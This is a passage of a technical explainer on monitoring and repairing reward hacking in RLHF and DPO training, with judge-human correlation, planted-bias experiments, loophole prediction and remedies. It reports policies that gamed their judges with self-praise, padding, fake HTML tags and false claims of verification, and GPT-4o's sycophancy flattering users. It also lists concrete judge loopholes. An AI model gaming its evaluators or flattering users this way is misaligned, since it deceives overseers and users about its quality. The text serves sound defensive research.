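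In such a case, a high ρ is not evidence against gaming, because a persuasive wrong answer that gets a high score from both the judge and a hurried rater strengthens the correlation between them. The correlation would drop only if the raters had more time, relevant expertise or access to the correct answer. For tasks with known answers, the false positive rate is a more direct measure than ρ, and a developer can track it at each checkpoint with the same raters.

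OpenAI had a comparable problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days and described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

According to that account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT responses. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

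OpenAI's standard pre-release tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the figures and the users' reactions were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI didn't publish any judge-human correlations, so we can't know how ρ behaved, but it would have depended on whose ratings counted as H. A reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should agree well with those ratings, even when users reward flattery. Akter and colleagues reported that correlation tracking caught 67% of responses that agreed with the user to please them, but their human scores came from annotators, not from the users being flattered. The judgement of OpenAI's expert testers differed from the reward signal, so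 a correlation based on their ratings would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

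## Which warning signs need no new human labels?

Human audits are slow, but between them a developer can watch several signs that need no new human ratings: how scores change on each prompt, new behaviors in the training logs, known loopholes in the judge, benchmark results and disagreement between judges. Developers can also use perturbation tests, such as Akter and colleagues' stress test, and signals inside the models, such as gradient norms, hidden states and the spread of scores in an ensemble of reward models. None of these signs measures human approval directly, and researchers have tested most of them only on small models, planted flaws or simulated runs.

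### Score changes on each prompt

A developer can score the responses to the same prompt at two successive checkpoints, with both the training judge and an evaluation judge, and see whether the scores move together. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, sorts these transitions by direction:

| Reward model's score | Evaluation judge's score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment |
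| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls | Falls | Optimisation collapse |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment |
| No change | No change | Conservative stagnation |

If only one score changes, the transition counts as mixed. A separate label, evaluator gaming, applies when two evaluation judges move in opposite directions.

The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A Claude model was the main evaluation judge and GPT-4o mini the second. Both rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. No people rated the responses, so "reward hacking" here means that the reward model's score rose while Claude's fell.

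PPO without a KL penalty had the highest rate, with 37 of 256 prompt-level transitions (14.45%) classed as reward hacking. In 3 of 12 settings, individual prompts showed reward hacking but the checkpoint averages never did. In one PPO run, both average scores rose between steps 200 and 500, yet 9 of the 64 prompts showed reward hacking.

Much of this could be noise, because each judge scored each response only once. Both scores changed in 120 of the 256 transitions. The reward model's score rose in 63 of those and Claude's fell in 64, so about 34 would count as reward hacking even if the two scores were unrelated, which is close to the 37 observed. Across all settings, ignoring changes smaller than 0.2 points cuts the number of reward-hacking transitions from 127 to 86.

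The settings with DPO or only supervised training had no reward hacking. But neither score changed in 418 of their 512 transitions, most likely because the responses were the same, so the result is little evidence that DPO is safe.

### A warning model with many false alarms

Abahana also trained a logistic regression to predict reward hacking from measurements taken before each transition, including the previous scores, KL, response length and repetition. The regression had an AUC of 0.821 and an average precision of 0.256.

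The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen reward-hacking transition a higher warning score than a randomly chosen transition without reward hacking. Random guessing would score 0.5. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged as the alarm threshold is lowered to catch more cases. Random guessing would score about 0.066 here, because 6.6% of the test transitions were reward hacking.

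The model was therefore fairly good at ranking transitions, but most of its alarms were false. The reported rates imply these counts for the 576 test transitions:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 30 | 8 |
| Other transitions | 150 | 388 |

The model caught 79% of the reward-hacking transitions, but only one in six of its alarms was correct. This is because it also flagged 28% of the other transitions, which were 14 times as common. Such a model could still save work, since a developer who reviewed only the flagged 31% of transitions would find most of the reward hacking.

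Performance on a new run could be much worse. Abahana split the transitions at random, without keeping those from the same prompt or training run together, so it tested the model on prompts and runs the model had already seen. Of the 64 prompts, 38 showed reward hacking more than once.

Chance may also explain some of its success. A high previous score from Claude was the strongest predictor, and a low previous score from the reward model also raised the predicted risk. Unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by scores closer to the average, so Claude's score would tend to fall and the reward model's to rise. That combination counts as reward hacking even if the policy hasn't learned anything.

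### Dating the start of gaming

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when gaming began, so it is hard to tell whether an alarm came in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting a known bias in the judge. In their environment, CHERRL, one language model scores each response from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second judge adds 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the total, while the researchers record the two parts separately.

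The experiments used four planted biases, which favoured particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. Each was tested on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessing phrases in the instruction-following tasks and the fixed format in the health questions, probably because these features were too rare there for the policy to discover.

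The researchers say gaming begins at the first step where the average bonus and the feature's frequency among top-scoring responses both pass set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step. Since the bonus is always 0 or 0.5, an average of 0.10 means that a fifth of the responses earned it. The starting step therefore marks when the feature has spread, whether or not the responses have become worse.

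Gaming tended to start sooner when the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones early in training. Ordinary training for quality probably made the feature more frequent, which gave the policy more chances to earn the bonus.

To detect the onset of gaming, the researchers built an agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing the training logs. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses to form a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, then checks the training steps in between to find when the behaviour spread.

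| Planted bias | Task | Onset (range over thresholds) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

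The estimates were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the fixed-format run, where the habit spread gradually. A general coding agent using the same language model was off by 33 steps. A simpler monitor, which looked at a few responses from each of 16 steps without comparing the steps with each other, missed the gaming in three of the six runs.

However, the agent read the logs after training had finished, when the late responses made the habit obvious. The test shows that the agent can tell afterwards when gaming happened, but not that it would detect gaming in time. The researchers also left out the two runs without gaming, so the agent's false alarm rate is unknown. The score without the bonus came from a language model too, although two of the researchers checked a sample, and their scores differed from the model's by 0.095 points on average.

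### Predicting loopholes before training

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, try to predict which flaw in a judge a policy will exploit first. Their judges check answers to mathematics problems against the correct answer. Some accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution.

A policy can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates:

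exposure = responses per step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

The result is the number of rewarded uses to expect per training step. In one run, with 256 responses per step, the two main candidates were:

| Trick | Share of responses | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming that an advanced algorithm confirmed the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
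| Claiming to be correct, with no real working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |

The policy exploited the first trick, starting at step 60, within the predicted window of steps 44 to 153. Someone who tested only the judge would have expected the policy to exploit the second.

A trick took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. Exposure had correctly identified the first trick in all 12, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six and the policy's frequency alone in two. The researchers then recorded predictions before ten more runs. The predictions were right in three of the four runs where a rule blocked one trick, and in all six where only two tricks had been planted.

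The covariance identity helps to explain this success. Lyu and colleagues also tested a score based on

share that use the trick × (acceptance rate of the trick − average acceptance rate)

This product is the covariance between using the trick and the judge's score. The same formula showed earlier whether lists would become more common. A score based on this covariance identified the first trick in the same 12 main runs. It was also slightly better than exposure at separating tricks that took hold from those that didn't (AUC 0.993 against 0.974).

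The researchers had to plant the 14 tricks through fine-tuning, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy used any of them. Three runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Every run used the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and the tricks became established only on hard problems.

The method also doesn't cover tricks missing from the list, and it predicts only which trick takes hold first. In three of the six two-trick runs, the other trick later replaced the first. A rule-based checker determined which answers were correct, but for essays or advice, a developer would need another standard, probably human ratings collected before training, to tell when the judge wrongly rewards a feature.

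### Stopping when benchmark scores fall

A developer can also stop training when the policy does worse on a downstream evaluation, which is a test outside training, such as a benchmark. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping after the score falls twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. In the paper's main test, 98.3% of the runs this rule stopped were over-optimising. The rule caught 99.3% of over-optimising runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of over-optimising runs.

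These figures come from a simulator, not from trained models. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked partway through and then fell. In the others, it kept rising apart from random noise. The test therefore mainly shows that two consecutive falls can distinguish a falling curve from a rising one. The researchers say the main missing test is a replay of real training runs.

A real run may also level off. If quality is constant and the scores vary only at random, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order. With six evaluations, the rule would stop about half of such runs. Stopping does little harm if training was no longer helping, but the alarm would not be evidence of gaming. More noise also made the rule less reliable in the simulator. At the highest noise level tested, 81% of its alarms were correct and it caught 70% of the over-optimising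 runs.

The rule reacts late because it requires two falls after the peak. With an evaluation every 15% of the run, it saved 9.9% of the planned computing. Evaluating every 5% raised the saving to 24.1%, and evaluating every 30% cut it to less than 1%.

The choice of benchmark also matters. When CHERRL's policy learned to praise itself in the instruction tasks, its score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, went from 10.3 to 10.5, so a developer who tracked only Arena-Hard would have seen no reason to stop. The CHERRL researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favors some of the same habits.

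### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

If two judges start to disagree about a policy's responses, at least one of them must be wrong. But judges can also share an error, which was the weakness of Bai and colleagues' test with two reward models. Write each judge's score as the human score H plus an error:

J₁ − J₂ = (H + e₁) − (H + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

The human score cancels out, and so does any error that both judges make.

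Adding judges helps less than one might expect when their errors are correlated. If c is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a c of 0.21 for ten judges built from five open models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each chose the preferred response in 91–93% of pairs from RewardBench. Yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

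Using judges from different companies doesn't make them independent. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as strongly correlated between companies as between three Gemini models. Errors were much less correlated between strong and weak models, at 0.07. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three strongest judges alone was still more accurate.

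Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used human judgments as the standard. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. The reported percentages imply these counts for 1,000 items:

| | Majority of judges right | Majority of judges wrong |
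|---|---|---|
| All nine judges agreed | 290 | 29 |
| Judges disagreed | 430 | 251 |

Disagreement among the judges flagged 90% of the panel's mistakes, but it also flagged 430 correct decisions. The 29 mistakes the judges made unanimously are the most dangerous during training, because the policy can keep exploiting flaws the judges share if a developer fixes only the flaws that make them disagree.

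Abahana's results offer a small test of whether disagreement between judges during training is a sign of reward hacking. It wasn't in this case, since Claude's and GPT-4o mini's scores moved in opposite directions in 11.8% of the reward-hacking transitions and 15.0% of the stable ones. Disagreement between their average scores was also easy to overinterpret, because the averages moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 checkpoint transitions, but in only one when changes of up to 0.1 points were ignored.

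A comparison is more useful when the second judge is clearly better than the training judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked training judges against a panel of stronger judges. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the share of newly rewarded criteria that the panel considered unmet rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, a stronger training judge, the shares were lower and showed no upward trend. The panel was not a human standard, so the study can't rule out errors shared by the panel and the training judge.

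One such error can come from the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded responses for including something, so the policy scored higher by adding material even as its answers became less concise and less accurate. Any judge that applies the same rubric is likely to reward this too, so changing a second judge's instructions can reveal more than changing its underlying model.

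### Choosing between the signs

| Sign | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score changes on each prompt | A second judge and the same prompts at every checkpoint | Prompts where the training judge's score rises and the other judge's falls | Errors that both judges share; noise can look like gaming |
| Agent reading the logs | Saved responses and scores from many steps | A recognisable habit that spreads | Gaming without a visible pattern; its value as a live alarm is unknown |
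| Exposure | A list of tricks, samples from the policy and a way to tell when the judge is wrong | The trick that the policy is likely to exploit first | Tricks not on the list, and those that take over later |
| Benchmark scores | Frequent tests that don't depend on the training judge | Loss of an ability that the benchmark measures | Flaws that the benchmark ignores or rewards; the alarm comes after the peak |
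| Disagreement between judges | Judges that make different mistakes | Flaws that only some of the judges have | Flaws that all the judges share |

Exposure is the only one of the five that a developer can calculate before training starts. The others can help the developer decide when to bring a human audit forward, but should not be used to choose which responses people rate. If people rate only the flagged responses, the resulting ρ isn't comparable with a baseline from a random sample, and raters will never see gaming that every judge misses. Extra ratings of flagged responses can help explain an alarm, as long as the developer leaves them out when calculating ρ.

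## What should be done when the correlation falls?

A developer should first check that the fall is real, then read the responses on which the judge and people disagree most, and then change the training. The checks come first because they need few new ratings, while repairing a judge can take a thousand or more. No experiment has established this order. Almost all the evidence on repairs comes from gold judges or tasks with known answers, not from human ratings.

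### Confirming the fall

The first check is to collect a new batch of ratings for the same checkpoint. If ρ is still low, the developer can use the slope of H on J to check whether the spread of scores has narrowed, and collect new ratings of the reference policy's old responses to check whether the raters have changed. Training can continue during these checks if the developer saves checkpoints, so a false alarm causes little delay.

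Training can still help after a confirmed fall in the correlation. By the covariance identity, slightly more optimisation raises human scores as long as the slope within prompts is positive. Suppose the slope has fallen from 0.84 to 0.42, so that each judge point now brings half the human gain. With 100 independent labels, the 95% margin is about ±0.11, so training is still helping, at half the earlier rate. A reasonable rule is to start repairing the judge at this stage and to stop training once the 95% interval includes zero. The developer should also check that people still prefer the current policy's responses to the reference policy's, since a trick that appears in every response leaves both ρ and the slope unchanged.

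### Reading the disagreements

With two responses per prompt, the developer can put the judge's and the human raters' scores on a common scale and look for prompts where they favour different responses by the widest margins. Some of these disagreements will come from careless ratings, because sorting by disagreement also selects for error. The developer can find and remove those ratings by having a second group of raters, who haven't seen the first ratings, score the same responses.

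The next step is to compare the responses that the judge overrates with a random sample. If 24 of 40 overrated responses contain lists but only 8 of 40 random ones do, lists are a likely cause. The developer can test this by removing the lists and having both the judge and people score the responses again. If only the judge's scores drop, the judge is rewarding the format.

If the overrated responses share a single habit, a narrow fix may be enough, such as the format penalty that Akter and colleagues tried, or extra comparisons in which the plainer response wins. If they have nothing obvious in common, the judge probably needs a broader set of fresh labels. Sometimes the judge will be right, for example when hurried raters missed a factual error. The developer should then improve the ratings rather than change the judge.

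### Stopping or going back

Stopping training keeps the gains so far and gives up any later ones. In the earlier worked example, where the human score peaks at t = 2, ρ has fallen to 0.63 by t = 1, and training has achieved three quarters of the possible gain in human score. Stopping at t = 3, equally far past the peak, gives the same human score.

If training has gone too far, the developer can return to the checkpoint that people rated highest, which may come after the first warning. When the ratings of several checkpoints are too close to distinguish, the earliest is safer because it has drifted least from the reference policy. Going back discards only the training done after the chosen checkpoint, but training against the same judge will cause the same problem again unless something else changes.

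### Fresh labels and a retrained judge

Training a reward model on human comparisons of the current policy's responses can help it score such responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested how much this helps over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold judge labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and ran PPO against it. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

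In the first round, gold scores collapsed and became negative once KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Fresh pairs helped even without a larger dataset. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 pairs held up much better than those trained on the first round's 1,000. Pooling the pairs from every round worked best, especially at a KL between 50 and 200, though by the fourth round this required four times as much data and correspondingly longer reward-model training.

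Restarting the policy from the reference policy in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the responses after such long training. Starting from a mixture of the trained policy's weights and its initial weights gave steady improvement on average but did not rescue the worst runs. A developer who retrains the judge should therefore usually also return to the reference policy, or at least to a checkpoint from before the gaming.

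The main cost is labelling. A thousand comparisons per round is far more than the 63 or so ratings needed to detect a fall from 0.84 to 0.61, and these models are too small to show how many comparisons a large one would need. The audit ratings can't double as training data, because a reward model trained on them will agree with people on those responses whether or not it has improved on others. The retrained judge also needs its own baseline, because its correlation isn't comparable with the old judge's.

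### Updating the judge without new labels

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose R2M, a method that needs fewer resources. An ordinary reward model scores a response from its text alone. R2M also uses the policy's hidden states, the numbers its network computes internally as it processes the response. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a new training pair. It then updates only the small parts of the reward model that process the hidden states and produce the final score. A second loss term widens the differences between scores when the responses to a prompt score almost the same.

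On AlpacaEval 2, R2M raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate from 28.4% to 34.5% with one of the two reinforcement learning algorithms tested. The responses were about 8% shorter, so the gain didn't come from padding. With random noise in place of the hidden states, the win rate fell to 25.4%, which suggests that the hidden states carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, and the method added little computing time.

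However, AlpacaEval's verdicts and UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4 models, so these results don't show better agreement with people. R2M also takes its training labels from the reward model's ranking. If the reward model overrates lists, R2M labels the response with a list as preferred, and the update may strengthen the bias. The higher accuracy on UltraFeedback doesn't rule this out, because the policy didn't write those test responses. R2M is therefore more promising when the policy's responses have become unlike those the judge was trained on than when a developer has already found a specific bias.

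Monitoring is also harder because the reward model changes at every step and a text's score depends on which checkpoint supplied the hidden states. A developer would have to save both models at each checkpoint to tell whether ρ fell because the responses changed or because the judge did.

### Holding the policy closer to the reference

Raising β increases the penalty for drift. In the worked example, raising it from 0.33 to 0.5 moves the ideal policy's t from 3 back to 2, where human scores peak. This is much like returning to an earlier checkpoint, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acted like early stopping.

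Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the square root of the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead of the KL divergence. χ² grows much faster than KL when a rare response becomes common, so a policy gains far less from producing text that the reference policy would almost never produce.

The table compares the two penalties in their RLHF experiment, where the standard was a gold judge:

| Penalty | Median gold score | Standard deviation over five runs |
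|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| None | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 0.07 |

The experiment strongly supports using some penalty but barely distinguishes the KL penalty from the chi-squared penalty, since their medians differ by less than the standard deviation of the KL runs. The chi-squared penalty gave less variable results and seemed to work over a wider range of strengths. Both rows use the strength that gave the best gold score. To choose a strength the same way, a developer would need human ratings of several complete runs.

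Laidlaw and colleagues' theory suggests a penalty strength of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the judge's scores, which is 0.53 standard deviations when r is 0.85. Because r is the correlation on the reference policy's responses, a fall in ρ later in training doesn't change it, so a developer can't use the formula to decide how much to strengthen the penalty in response.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the judge's score

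Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restrain training without tying the policy to its starting point. They reason that a judge is often wrong where a tiny change in a response causes a large jump in its score, because people's opinion of the response would barely change. Gradient regularisation steers the policy away from these sharp peaks in the judge's score and towards flatter areas. It does this by penalising the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average judge score changes with the policy's weights.

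The method computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the update. In one set of mathematics runs, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became only about 1% longer.

The clearest test used GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The judge, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, scored each response from 1 to 5 with access to the correct answer. Without regularisation, the smaller policy's judge scores rose sharply, while its accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to raise its scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The table gives final accuracy against the known answers for policies trained with this judge and with an exact rule-based check.

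| Regularisation | 0.5B policy, exact check | 0.5B policy, LLM judge | 1.5B policy, exact check | 1.5B policy, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation gave the best result in every column, but it didn't make the LLM judge as good as the exact check. With the smaller policy, the gap was still 15 points.

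The method also did best in an RLHF test on general instructions. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with it won 59.2% of comparisons with the reference responses, against 52.8% for one trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4.1 nano judged these comparisons and had also labelled the reward model's training data, so shared errors may have inflated all the win rates.

The gradient grew as gaming began in the GSM8K run, so it could be a warning sign that is easy to measure. Ackermann and colleagues caution that a judge may also have broad, flat areas where it is wrong. A constant bonus for any response with a list might create such an area, since small changes in wording wouldn't affect the bonus. Regularisation could then push the policy towards the error while the gradient stayed small. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose from a fixed set of tokens.

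### Robust optimisation and ensembles

A developer can train for the worst case instead of trusting one judge. Liu and colleagues base a training method on their formula for the worst true reward with a given correlation r. Each step updates the policy to improve its score under the least favourable set of preferences that still has correlation r with the judge on the reference policy's responses. They suggest estimating r from a labelled sample and using the lower end of its confidence interval if caution matters most. With a measured correlation of 0.84 and 100 labels, the lower end would be 0.77.

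An older approach is to train an ensemble of reward models and optimise a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied this with a gold judge in place of people. Liu and colleagues compared an ensemble with their own method and the chi-squared penalty, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge:

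| Method | Training judge's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −0.29 | 15.97 |
| Ensemble | −0.17 | 16.12 |
| Robust optimisation | −0.21 | 16.32 |
| Chi-squared penalty | −0.23 | 16.51 |

Among the three trained policies, those with higher scores from the training judge had lower gold scores. Robust optimisation's gain was about a third smaller than the chi-squared penalty's, but it did better under the worst-case preferences, which may be very unlike what people actually want. Robust optimisation suits cases where a bad outcome would matter much more than a missed improvement.

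Ensembles are a weak remedy because their members share errors. If the errors were as strongly correlated as those of Hossain and colleagues' three strong judges, averaging an unlimited number of members would still leave 56% of a single member's error variance. Taking the lowest score doesn't help if every member overrates the same response. In the iterated RLHF study, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one, although ensembles of larger reward models came close to the results of pooling all the data.

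### Options for RLHF and DPO

| Option | RLHF | Offline DPO | Iterated DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable, if the developer also discards pairs from the bad rounds |
| Fresh human labels | Retrain the reward model | Collect pairs from the current policy | Replace bad labels and retrain the labelling judge |
| Staying near the reference | KL or chi-squared penalty | Larger β, which acts only on the stored pairs | Larger β, which acts on each round's new pairs |
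| R2M | Suitable if unfamiliar responses are the problem | No separate reward model to update | Untested |
| Gradient regularisation or robust optimisation | Tested with models as the standard | Untested | Untested |

In offline DPO, retraining the judge that labelled the pairs changes nothing unless the developer also relabels them or collects new ones. The easiest response is to go back to an earlier checkpoint. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs with a small β, the best checkpoint was often the one a quarter of the way through training. Laidlaw and colleagues mention a DPO-like algorithm with a chi-squared penalty, but describe the work behind it as mainly theoretical.

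Methods that help RLHF don't always help DPO. Ackermann and colleagues tried regularly replacing the reference policy with the current one, which led the policy to settle on flatter reward peaks. With an 8-billion-parameter gold judge, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% under reinforcement learning. Under DPO, the win rate went from 45.9% to 45.5%, and the other three models changed by less than two points. The researchers suspect that DPO doesn't benefit because it has no reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

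For iterated DPO, the results of the RLHF study suggest pooling the preference pairs from all rounds and restarting training from the original model, but the study didn't test DPO.

### Keeping the correlation out of the training objective

If a developer rewarded the policy for keeping ρ high, the policy could learn to raise ρ without improving its responses. For example, it could occasionally write a terrible response, which both the judge and people would score very low. By the range-restriction formula, doubling the spread of the judge's scores is enough to raise ρ from 0.61 to 0.84. The average response would get worse, but ρ would no longer be low enough to warn the developer.

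The same problem can arise without a formal training objective. Suppose a developer tries five fixes that all fail, leaving the true correlation at 0.61. With 100 labels per fix, the highest of the five measured correlations will be about 0.68 on average. If the developer chooses that fix and reports its ρ, the apparent improvement will be due to chance.

The developer should keep the audit ratings out of training and test the fix on new prompts. Raters who don't know which policy wrote which response can compare the repaired policy with the best earlier checkpoint. If they don't prefer the repaired policy, the earlier checkpoint is the better choice, even if the repaired policy has a higher judge-human correlation.
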